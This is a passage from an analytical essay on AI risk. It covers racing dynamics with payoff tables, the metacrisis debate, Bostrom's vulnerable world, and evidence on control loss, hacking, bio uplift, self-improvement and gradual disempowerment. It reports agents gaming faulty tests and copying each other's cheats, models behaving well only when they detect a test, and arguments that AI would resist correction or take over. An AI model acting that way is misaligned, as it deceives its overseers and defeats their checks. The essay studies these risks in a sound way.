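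O'Neill and colleagues want to align AI by first giving up economic growth as a goal. But if Schmachtenberger is right, two countries that had both given up that goal could still race to build a dangerous AI, because each would fear the other's army.

Schmachtenberger doesn't defend capitalism, though. He says that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI within capitalism and a world of competing states. His theory is more demanding than the anti-capitalist one because it requires people to overcome something much older than capitalism. He also expects a country that reforms alone to lose, whereas a socialist can hope that it will set an example.

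### The trap

Alexander's (2014) essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which gave El and Zou their title, did much to popularize the idea that competition can produce results nobody wants. In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off when everyone does it. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they soon begin to question whether to keep running theirs.

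Alexander doesn't believe Moloch literally exists. A passage in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* explains that imagining the system as an agent makes it obvious how far it is from being one. Alexander also considered whether Moloch was simply capitalism. *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* quotes his answer that capitalism is a big piece of it but "doesn't quite fit".

Two AI developers, A and B, can fall into the same trap. Each can be careful, testing its systems thoroughly before release, or fast. The invented numbers below show each developer's overall result, with A's first.

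| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by going fast, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both go fast and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking says Moloch is usually a version of it with many players. Neither developer has to be stupid or unusually greedy for this to happen, because going fast is the better move for each of them even when both know all the payoffs.

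### Two ways out

An outside authority could fine any developer that goes fast. With a fine of *p*, going fast against a careful rival yields 4 − *p*, while being careful yields 3. Against a fast rival, going fast yields 2 − *p* and being careful yields 1. Being careful is therefore better in both cases if *p* is more than 1. If the authority catches only one offender in four, the fine must be more than 4 to have the same effect on a developer that weighs the fine by the chance of being caught.

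Alternatively, the developers could come to care about each other. Suppose each adds to its own result a fraction *w* of its rival's. If the rival is careful, being careful is worth 3 + 3*w* and going fast is worth 4 + *w*. If the rival is fast, being careful is worth 1 + 4*w* and going fast is worth 2 + 2*w*. In both cases, being careful is worth more when *w* is greater than 1/2. So if each developer gives its rival's result more than half the weight it gives its own, both will be careful without the need for fines.

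Changing values first only works if both developers change. Suppose only A does. A is careful, B goes fast, and A gets 1 while B gets 4. A may not regret this. If A values B's result at 0.6 of its own, it rates this outcome at 3.4 and a race at 3.2. But B now has four times as much as A of whatever the numbers measure, and B will probably build the next generation of AI. Wilberg's essay attributes the same thought to Schmachtenberger, that a company that adopted a culture of wisdom would lose its market to one that worshipped speed.

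Fining only A has the same result. A is careful, B goes fast, and they get 1 and 4 respectively. So the trap gives no reason to prefer new values to new rules, because either has to apply to both developers. Rules may have a small advantage, because a rival's data centre is easier to inspect than its values.

Within one country, a government can usually enforce limits on competitors. Schmachtenberger's example is a national forest, which survives because the police are stronger than the logging companies. Between countries there is no such enforcer, and each side suspects the other of cheating in secret. He thinks agreement is still possible when everybody understands that even the winner of the race would lose, as the nuclear powers came to see during the Cold War.

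The Sabbath, another of his examples, combines both remedies. If some people work seven days a week, they get ahead, and the rest must do the same until nobody has time for their children. Biblical law made Sabbath-breaking punishable by death. But believers also wanted to keep the day and used it to think about which goals were worth having, so compliance depended less on the penalty.

### What the numbers leave out

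The table shows results only for the two developers. Suppose that each time one of them goes fast, the public suffers a loss of 100. A developer that gave the public's losses just over 1% of the weight it gives its own results would then be careful, because the weighted loss would be slightly more than its gain of 1 from going fast. Ordinary decency toward the public might therefore be enough, without either developer having to care about its competitor.

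However, it would do so only if the developer believed in the loss. As Schmachtenberger and Hagens discuss, OpenAI began partly out of concern for safety, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for similar reasons, yet both companies ended up in the race. A company that considers itself the responsible one can conclude that the world will be safer if it wins. If its rival thinks the same, both will go fast and believe they are doing the right thing. Better values can't prevent this without better judgement about the risk.

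Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too gloomy, because people are not completely selfish and seldom play such a game only once. Repetition does make a large difference. Suppose each developer stays careful until the other goes fast, and after that both go fast in every round. The developer that goes fast first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later one. Going fast first therefore leaves it worse off overall if it expects more than one further round and the other developer is sure to notice.

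People often expect to deal with each other again, which probably explains why so much of life is not a race to the bottom. A shopkeeper who could cheat a customer today wants her to come back next week. AI is a harder case because some developers expect the first company with a vastly superhuman system to gain a permanent lead. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to behave well, because they don't expect to compete again.

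### One cause or several?

The trap explains a lot, but perhaps not everything people attribute to it. Alexander's essay gives fourteen examples, including arms races, governments that cut taxes to attract business, and cancer. In *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg (2025) finds no dynamic common to all of them. He distinguishes perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection, though some of the examples combine all three.

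The distinction affects the remedy. A Soviet factory that made absurdly heavy chandeliers needed a better target, and had no rival to negotiate with. Two navies building battleships against each other need a treaty. Cancer cells can't make agreements, so a surgeon has to remove them. Calling all three "Moloch" correctly suggests that nobody intended the result, but it doesn't explain what to do in each case.

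A cause can also be too general to be useful. Every house fire needs oxygen, but fire inspectors look at wiring and stoves. Some archives do keep their oxygen low to prevent fires, but this wouldn't suit a home. Rivalry is a little like oxygen. It has produced arms races, but also cheap solar panels and several competing vaccines within a year of a new disease. Schmachtenberger would answer that technology is now so powerful that the old benefits no longer justify the risk. This may be true, but it makes the power of particular technologies a large part of the explanation.

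Wilberg, who is sympathetic to the theory, says that researchers in AI governance already study races, bad incentives and the links between global risks. He thinks the metacrisis adds a view of civilisation itself as a misaligned system, and a second danger to avoid. The written version of his talk, *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, explains that Schmachtenberger sees the world drifting towards either catastrophes, if rivals stay uncoordinated, or tyranny, if somebody becomes powerful enough to control them all. Schmachtenberger wants a "third attractor", a way for very large numbers of people to make wise decisions together without a ruler, and mentions Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as a small step towards it.

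Alexander's essay ends with the hope that a "Gardener", which he imagined as a superintelligent AI, would defeat Moloch by optimising for human values. Schmachtenberger thinks an AI in charge of everything would be a dystopia, with one point of failure and no checks on its power. The two describe the problem in very similar ways but disagree completely about whether AI is the solution. Schmachtenberger admits that putting his own alternative into practice is "a real, real tricky thing".

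### The heart attack and the diet

Effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good, have argued about whether this should change their priorities. In a fictional dialogue written for them, Diego, a tired AI safety researcher, makes the case for the metacrisis, and his boss, Amina, raises doubts.

Diego has been working on a technique to keep AI systems under control. Even if it works and one leading company adopts it, he says, the others may not. If the first three powerful systems use it, a fourth that doesn't could still kill everyone. Amina replies that safe systems of similar power would stop the first unsafe one, and that laws could keep companies from releasing unsafe systems. Diego answers that somebody will then engineer a pandemic or find a cheap way to make a nuclear bomb, and that nobody can keep stopping new dangers one by one forever.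 He blames the culture that keeps producing these dangers, in which people assume that humans are rivals by nature, that more technology and wealth are always good, and that markets will solve the remaining problems.

They score the idea on the three standards effective altruists commonly use: how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how much progress extra effort would bring. Diego's quick guesses are 10 out of 10 for size, 9 for neglect and 2 for the chance of progress. The 2 matters most, because a huge, neglected problem that nobody knows how to reduce is a poor use of a career.

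Amina says a patient having a heart attack needs a defibrillator, not a low-fat diet. Diego thinks powerful AI may take longer to arrive than she expects, that culture sometimes changes quickly, and that AI could speed up that change. By the end, he asks only that some effective altruists work on the metacrisis while the rest continue their current work. That request is much easier to accept than the claim that everyone else is treating symptoms.

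Several readers were unconvinced. One thought that a single solution to five problems was less likely to exist than five specialised solutions, since the most effective ideas tend to be narrow. Suppose, for illustration, that each specialised solution has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others, and one grand reform has a 10% chance of solving all five problems at once. The specialised solutions would then solve two and a half problems on average, and the reform half a problem. But the chance that all five specialised solutions work is only about 3%, so the reform is the better choice if leaving any one problem unsolved would be fatal. The objection is therefore strong for ordinary problems and much weaker for the kind that worries Diego, as long as somebody can justify the 10%.

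Others objected that culture usually changes over generations, while AI has been improving by the month. That difference matters a lot in deciding where effort should go first. Diego's point about fast cultural change is true of slang and fashion, but less obviously true of the belief that a country should keep up with its rivals.

A more damaging complaint is that the terms are vague. Diego's definition of culture includes a society's assumptions, symbols, values and ways of making sense of things, and one reader pointed out that values might matter a great deal and symbols hardly at all. Another reader tried to work out what solving the metacrisis would involve, and came up with answers as different as citizens' assemblies, meditation, combining rival philosophies and writing books about cooperation. If all of these count, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the effort had failed.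 The payoff table is much better in this respect, because anyone can check whether a proposed reform changes the numbers.

Readers also disliked the suggestion that the risks are all equally serious. A common cause doesn't make its effects equally large. Smoking causes both bad breath and lung cancer, but a doctor with limited time would focus on the cancer. If AI is now far more dangerous than, say, the loss of topsoil, then people who work only on AI may be addressing most of the total risk, even if both problems come from the same habits.

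Diego's appeal to history is also weak. He says every civilisation so far has destroyed itself, and his examples include the Mongols and the Ottomans. But the Ottoman Empire lost a world war, and its people lived on in the states that replaced it, so its fall is poor evidence about human extinction.

### The black ball

None of these replies fully answers Diego's main point, that solving risks one at a time must eventually fail. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* likewise argues that enormous investment may slow individual catastrophes, but that they remain "inevitable" while the generator functions behind them are in place.

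Nick Bostrom gives the strongest form of this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (technologies that mainly help) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one partly through luck. For example, nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, and he asks what would have happened if anyone could have built them from glass, metal and a battery.

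Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from its present condition. Governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no global authority can reliably stop states from harming the common good. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy a great deal even at their own expense. A society in that condition can handle many technologies that do some harm and still not survive one that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it.

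This supports Diego against anyone who thinks people can go on improvising, but it is much less helpful to those who want to change values first. If one person in a million would use a homemade nuclear bomb, that is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Even a moral awakening that reformed 99% of them would leave 80. Bostrom therefore puts more weight on extremely effective policing and global governance. These are very close to the central control that Schmachtenberger calls dystopian, and Bostrom knows they could be abused.

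The urn also doesn't prove that failure is inevitable. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, civilisation has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. At a constant risk, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. But if the chance is 5% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, civilisation has about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely, even though the risk never reaches zero.

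A great deal depends on whether dealing with one danger makes the next one easier to handle. People may learn nothing about viruses from patching a single AI model. But a country that has let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and found that its secrets stayed safe, may well let them into its data centres.

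## Does AI create dangers that earlier technologies did not?

Schmachtenberger traces most global risks to the same few causes, but makes an exception for an AI system that has its own goals and that nobody can switch off. The claim that AI creates new kinds of danger holds only if that exception is justified, which depends on what makes a danger new.

Each of the five features that could make a danger distinctive has a precedent: it arises against the wishes of the people who built the technology, spreads by copying, moves faster than the institutions that should deal with it, comes from a technology that speeds up its own development, or can never be undone.

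| Feature | Earlier example | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Arises against the builder's wishes | The Tacoma Narrows Bridge tore itself apart in a wind in 1940 | A system that gets around attempts to correct it |
| Spreads by copying | The Morris worm, a small program, clogged thousands of computers in 1988 | Copies that can do skilled work |
| Outpaces institutions | In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour | Similar speed in many fields at once |
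| Speeds up its own development | Machine tools made more precise machine tools | Automated research into better AI |
| Cannot be undone | Rats from ships wiped out island birds | A permanent loss of human control |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI differs from earlier technologies in its combination of dangerous properties. The bridge didn't look for a way around the engineers' repairs, and the worm couldn't write an improved version of itself. The paper adds that for this combination to lead to catastrophe, the harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and recovery would have to fail. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Proof that AI could cause a terrible accident wouldn't show that it could kill everyone, because people live in so many different places and conditions.

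### Could a well-meaning builder lose control?

A developer in a just society, with no investors to please and no rival to beat, could train a powerful model and test it for a year without seeing it misbehave. She would still have to decide whether to let it run part of the power grid, and having good values would not be enough for her to know whether that was safe.

She cannot tell from perfect behaviour in tests alone whether the model does what she wants everywhere or only in situations that resemble a test. A restaurant that recognises the health inspector can pass every visit and have a filthy kitchen the rest of the year. In November 2026, researchers writing in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because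 the setting looks fake or the temptation looks planted.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes the same problem with tests, and reports that experts disagree deeply about how likely people are to lose control of AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers to it.

A just society would help this developer a great deal. Her staff could report problems without fearing for their jobs, outsiders could check her work, and she could begin with systems too weak to do much damage. Engineers learned to build safer bridges after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, and she could learn from her failures in the same way as long as the early ones were small. But like every other developer, kind or greedy, she would still lack a reliable method for working out from a model's billions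 of numbers how it will behave in a new situation. She could therefore still lose control of it, although a just society would make her much less likely to go ahead before she understood what she had built.

### Goals nobody chose

The usual argument that an AI system might work against its makers starts from the way they train it.

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. It doesn't write a goal into the system.
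2. Several goals can produce the same scores in training, so the system may learn one that its developers didn't intend.
3. If the system plans far ahead, instrumental convergence will push it to gather resources and avoid being switched off.
4. It will then tend to get around people who try to correct it, and to behave well while they are watching.
5. If it is capable enough and connected to enough, it could succeed, and nobody could reverse the result.

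Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a clear example of step 2 in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. Throughout training, going right had earned the same score as getting the coin. The program still dodged obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them to pursue the wrong goal.

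None of this requires malice or consciousness, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress.

Step 3 is the weakest. The game-playing program had no plans beyond the end of the level. To gather resources for years, a system would need a goal that stayed the same across very different situations and had no natural end. Training may instead produce a set of loosely related habits, some of them bad. These can do serious damage without being part of a plan to escape control.

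The best reply is that companies are paying for long-range planning. An agent that spends weeks on a project is useless if it drops its goal at the first obstacle. This demand makes persistent goals more likely, but it doesn't make them open-ended, because the goal of finishing a project ends when the project is done.

### Cheating that spreads

There is now good evidence for the early steps. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a faulty automatic test. Their instructions told them not to get around the test and allowed them to report the fault, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

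Agents cheated 4% of the time when they had seen only legitimate work from their teammates, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After he planted one violation, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, though warnings from honest agents slowed the increase.

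People behave like this too. A new accountant at a firm where everyone pads expenses may soon pad hers. Someone who holds the symptom thesis could also point out that when Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any others do it. An organisation that accepts any work that passes its tests encourages cheating. But the agents had explicit instructions not to cheat, and the cheats spread even when they were rejected, so a better acceptance rule would have solved only part of the problem.

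The result also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests that developers can train this behaviour away. Recent models are good at recognising when they are being tested, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) argues that making models behave well individually won't be enough once they work together, and Vaid's networks support this argument.

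These were controlled programming exercises, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. AI systems did what their builders had told them not to do and picked up the behavior from each other. The exercises don't show any system seeking power, so step 3 still lacks evidence of this quality.

### Breaking into computers

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The company gave them access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

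If that estimate is right, a model on the ordinary trend would have reached the same skill by about November. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So the restriction gave defenders a head start of months.

People who use AI to break into computer systems have old motives, such as theft, and the software does what they ask. AI changes the scale of the attacks. A skilled burglar can rob one house at a time, whereas a thousand copies of a program can try to break into a thousand hospitals overnight. Defenders can run copies too, and one software fix can protect everyone who installs it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly people install fixes, which may take a very long time at a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment.

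### Help with biological weapons

Many people worry that a chatbot could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Models have done well on written biology tests, but these can't show whether someone will contaminate a sample. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic code. Some novices, chosen at random, could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet.

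Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. This is reassuring about those models, but almost everyone failed, so the trial could detect only a large effect. The AI group did a little better on four of the five individual tasks, which might be chance or a modest benefit that a bigger trial would confirm.

Models have also improved a lot since then. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for help with new kinds. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. A company may treat a threshold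 as reached because it can't rule that out, so these decisions are a poor guide to what a novice could do. Another trial with current models would be needed to settle that question.

This danger differs from loss of control because the model would be obeying its user. The virus, rather than the model, would copy itself and be impossible to recall. Better values would reduce the number of people who wanted such a virus, but Bostrom's argument about black balls implies that a handful could be enough. So the case for safeguards on this capability doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own.

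### AI that improves AI

No earlier technology could do much of the research needed to build its replacement. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that developers may soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, which could then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

Whether such a loop would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all of the research, so that software twice as good does twice as much research a month. Let *r* be the number of times the software doubles in quality whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long, so if the first takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6. If *r* is 1/2, each doubling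 takes twice as long, so the next two take 24 and 48 months. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The calculation above leaves out the chips and electricity that experiments need, which don't double just because the software has improved.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted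 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may instead have come from training models to reason at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger behind *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Nobody credited that speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Epoch AI likewise links an acceleration on three of its four measures of capability to the arrival of reasoning models.

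In November, Pachocki (2026) published a second set of data, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over many pieces. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.8 would have a loss of about 0.22.

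In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Each further improvement normally takes more computing power than the last, so one would expect the decline to slow.

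This could be the result of a feedback loop or of a company catching up. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports part of this argument, noting that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

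Broader indices of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. This is still a hypothesis. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measurements are getting harder to make.

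People still seem to supply much of the judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) had noted in July that agents beat human researchers on small budgets but lost to them on large ones.

The companies still take the possibility seriously. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Sienicki and Sienicki express the worry as a gap, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), between what AI systems can do and what people can understand and stop. Nobody can calculate *G*, because the two quantities have no common scale. But if AI research speeds up, *C*(control) must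 also grow faster to keep the gap from widening, which is difficult because committees and courts don't double their output every few months.

### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study how well AI works in practice, think this way of looking at AI is mistaken. They set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to bring enormous changes over decades.

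Their main reason is that a better model has no effect until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained very little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, when owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines and changed how they trained workers.

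In dangerous work, mistakes slow things down further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in testing, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first aligning it. A bank doesn't need to know whether a cashier is honest, because it limits the cash in the till, counts it every night and films the counter. For AI, they recommend audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and access only to what the task requires. Companies also raced to cut corners in earlier industries, and regulators largely ended this in meatpacking, on steamboats and in aviation. Among makers of self-driving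 cars, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that, because nobody can predict AI's effects well, societies should put resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, before restriction. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. The harms it predicts in that case, such as inequality, are ones that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies. This is close to the symptom thesis, but the paper calls for ordinary regulation rather than a new civilisation.

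Their position has moved a little. In a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference in Seoul that companies could achieve it in the lab, and that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past. But he argued in the talk, printed in the newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that it wouldn't lead automatically to superintelligence. A new medicine, for example, still needs clinical trials with thousands of people, which often take 10 to 15 years. He also reported that agents' reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose sharply.

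This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms. It is weaker for AI research, because the company that builds a model can use it on its own problems without a licence or a retrained workforce. OpenAI's loss data include a model that it was using only internally. The argument is also weaker for hacking, because slow adoption delays a hospital's repairs, while criminals can use AI without waiting for procurement approval.

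The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend also have to stay in place. Every check takes time, and a firm under pressure will be tempted to remove those that rarely find anything. They expect the market to favour good control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to sell. Market pressure works against frequent mistakes, but not against a system that is reliable for years and then fails disastrously. It also doesn't help much if people hand over decisions gradually and willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although outside regulators have the least power over rivalry between armies.

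Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring human abilities close to any ultimate limit. They replied that human ability comes from learning and tools, not biology. But in chess, a person and a computer together could beat the best computer only for some years after computers beat the world champion. Eventually the person had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but expect few other tasks to go the same way.

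### Which predictions 2026 has tested

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

They are still right about forecasting, but only barely. Their prediction was chiefly about teams of trained forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professionals with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

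Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has held up less well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their prediction covered only acts against one's own interests, and that people often give to charity willingly. But they made it because they thought trained humans were already close to the limit of persuasion, and the canvassers evidently weren't. Fears of secret mass manipulation also look exaggerated. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views over that period, and opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point.

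Two later results contradicted Narayanan's remark in July that language models seemed nowhere near the great "Eureka moments" of science. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that in October an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption of computer science. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified the result as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

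But a computer can check a proof line by line, and Narayanan had also said that AI does best where answers can be checked automatically. METR tried and failed to get useful test designs out of the models, which is consistent with this. Kapoor said in November that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. Their most important prediction, that the economy will change slowly, will take much longer than a year to test.

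### A three-year warning

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, is much more worried. In November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

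Vaid's experiments clearly show that kind of gaming, so Christiano's premise is sound. His conclusion is a judgement, since no experiment has produced a probability of takeover. The weakest step in the argument lies somewhere between cheating on a programming test and taking over the world. His judgement is still worth more than a stranger's guess, because he helped to invent the methods he is worried about. Other experts with access to the same public evidence disagree with him, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. Christiano has at least given a date. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2029, that will count against him, but only to a degree, because he predicted a high risk, not a certainty.

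## Could AI fix today's values and powers in place?

Christiano fears that AI systems will take power. People could also lose power without any machine trying to take it, or a few people could use obedient machines to take it from everyone else. Researchers who study these dangers agree that a society's values matter more than any machine, but they still think AI is central because it may determine whether those values can still change.

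In 1750 most European empires relied on slavery. Over the next century and a half it became illegal almost everywhere, because enslaved people revolted, campaigners changed voters' minds, and the planters who profited grew old and lost their influence. If the planters had been able to keep their power forever, it would have made little difference that most people came to despise slavery. So someone who accepts the symptom thesis and wants new organising values also has reason to worry that AI could fix today's values and powers in place.

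### Why institutions need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how people could lose power without a takeover. They call an economy, culture or state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's systems are fairly well aligned, though they don't claim that these systems are just. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The other, which they think may matter more, is that these systems can't run without people's work and consent. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

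In the US, pay for labour has been around 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so most of the economy is people making things for other people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. If AI can do the harder tasks too, people who lose their jobs may have no harder job to move into, and they will then have less to spend.

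States, including dictatorships, need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to share power. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could keep such an ideology going by writing and spreading it themselves. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the trouble starts in culture, since people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. It also argues that social media algorithms have already shifted elections. The evidence for mass persuasion by machines is weaker than that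 claim suggests, and the chatbot that covertly argued with people for eight weeks hardly changed their opinions.

### A government that lives on AI profits

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments can often ignore the public, because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could put every government in this position. The invented figures below show how, assuming a 30% tax on both wages and profits.

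| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 5,000 |
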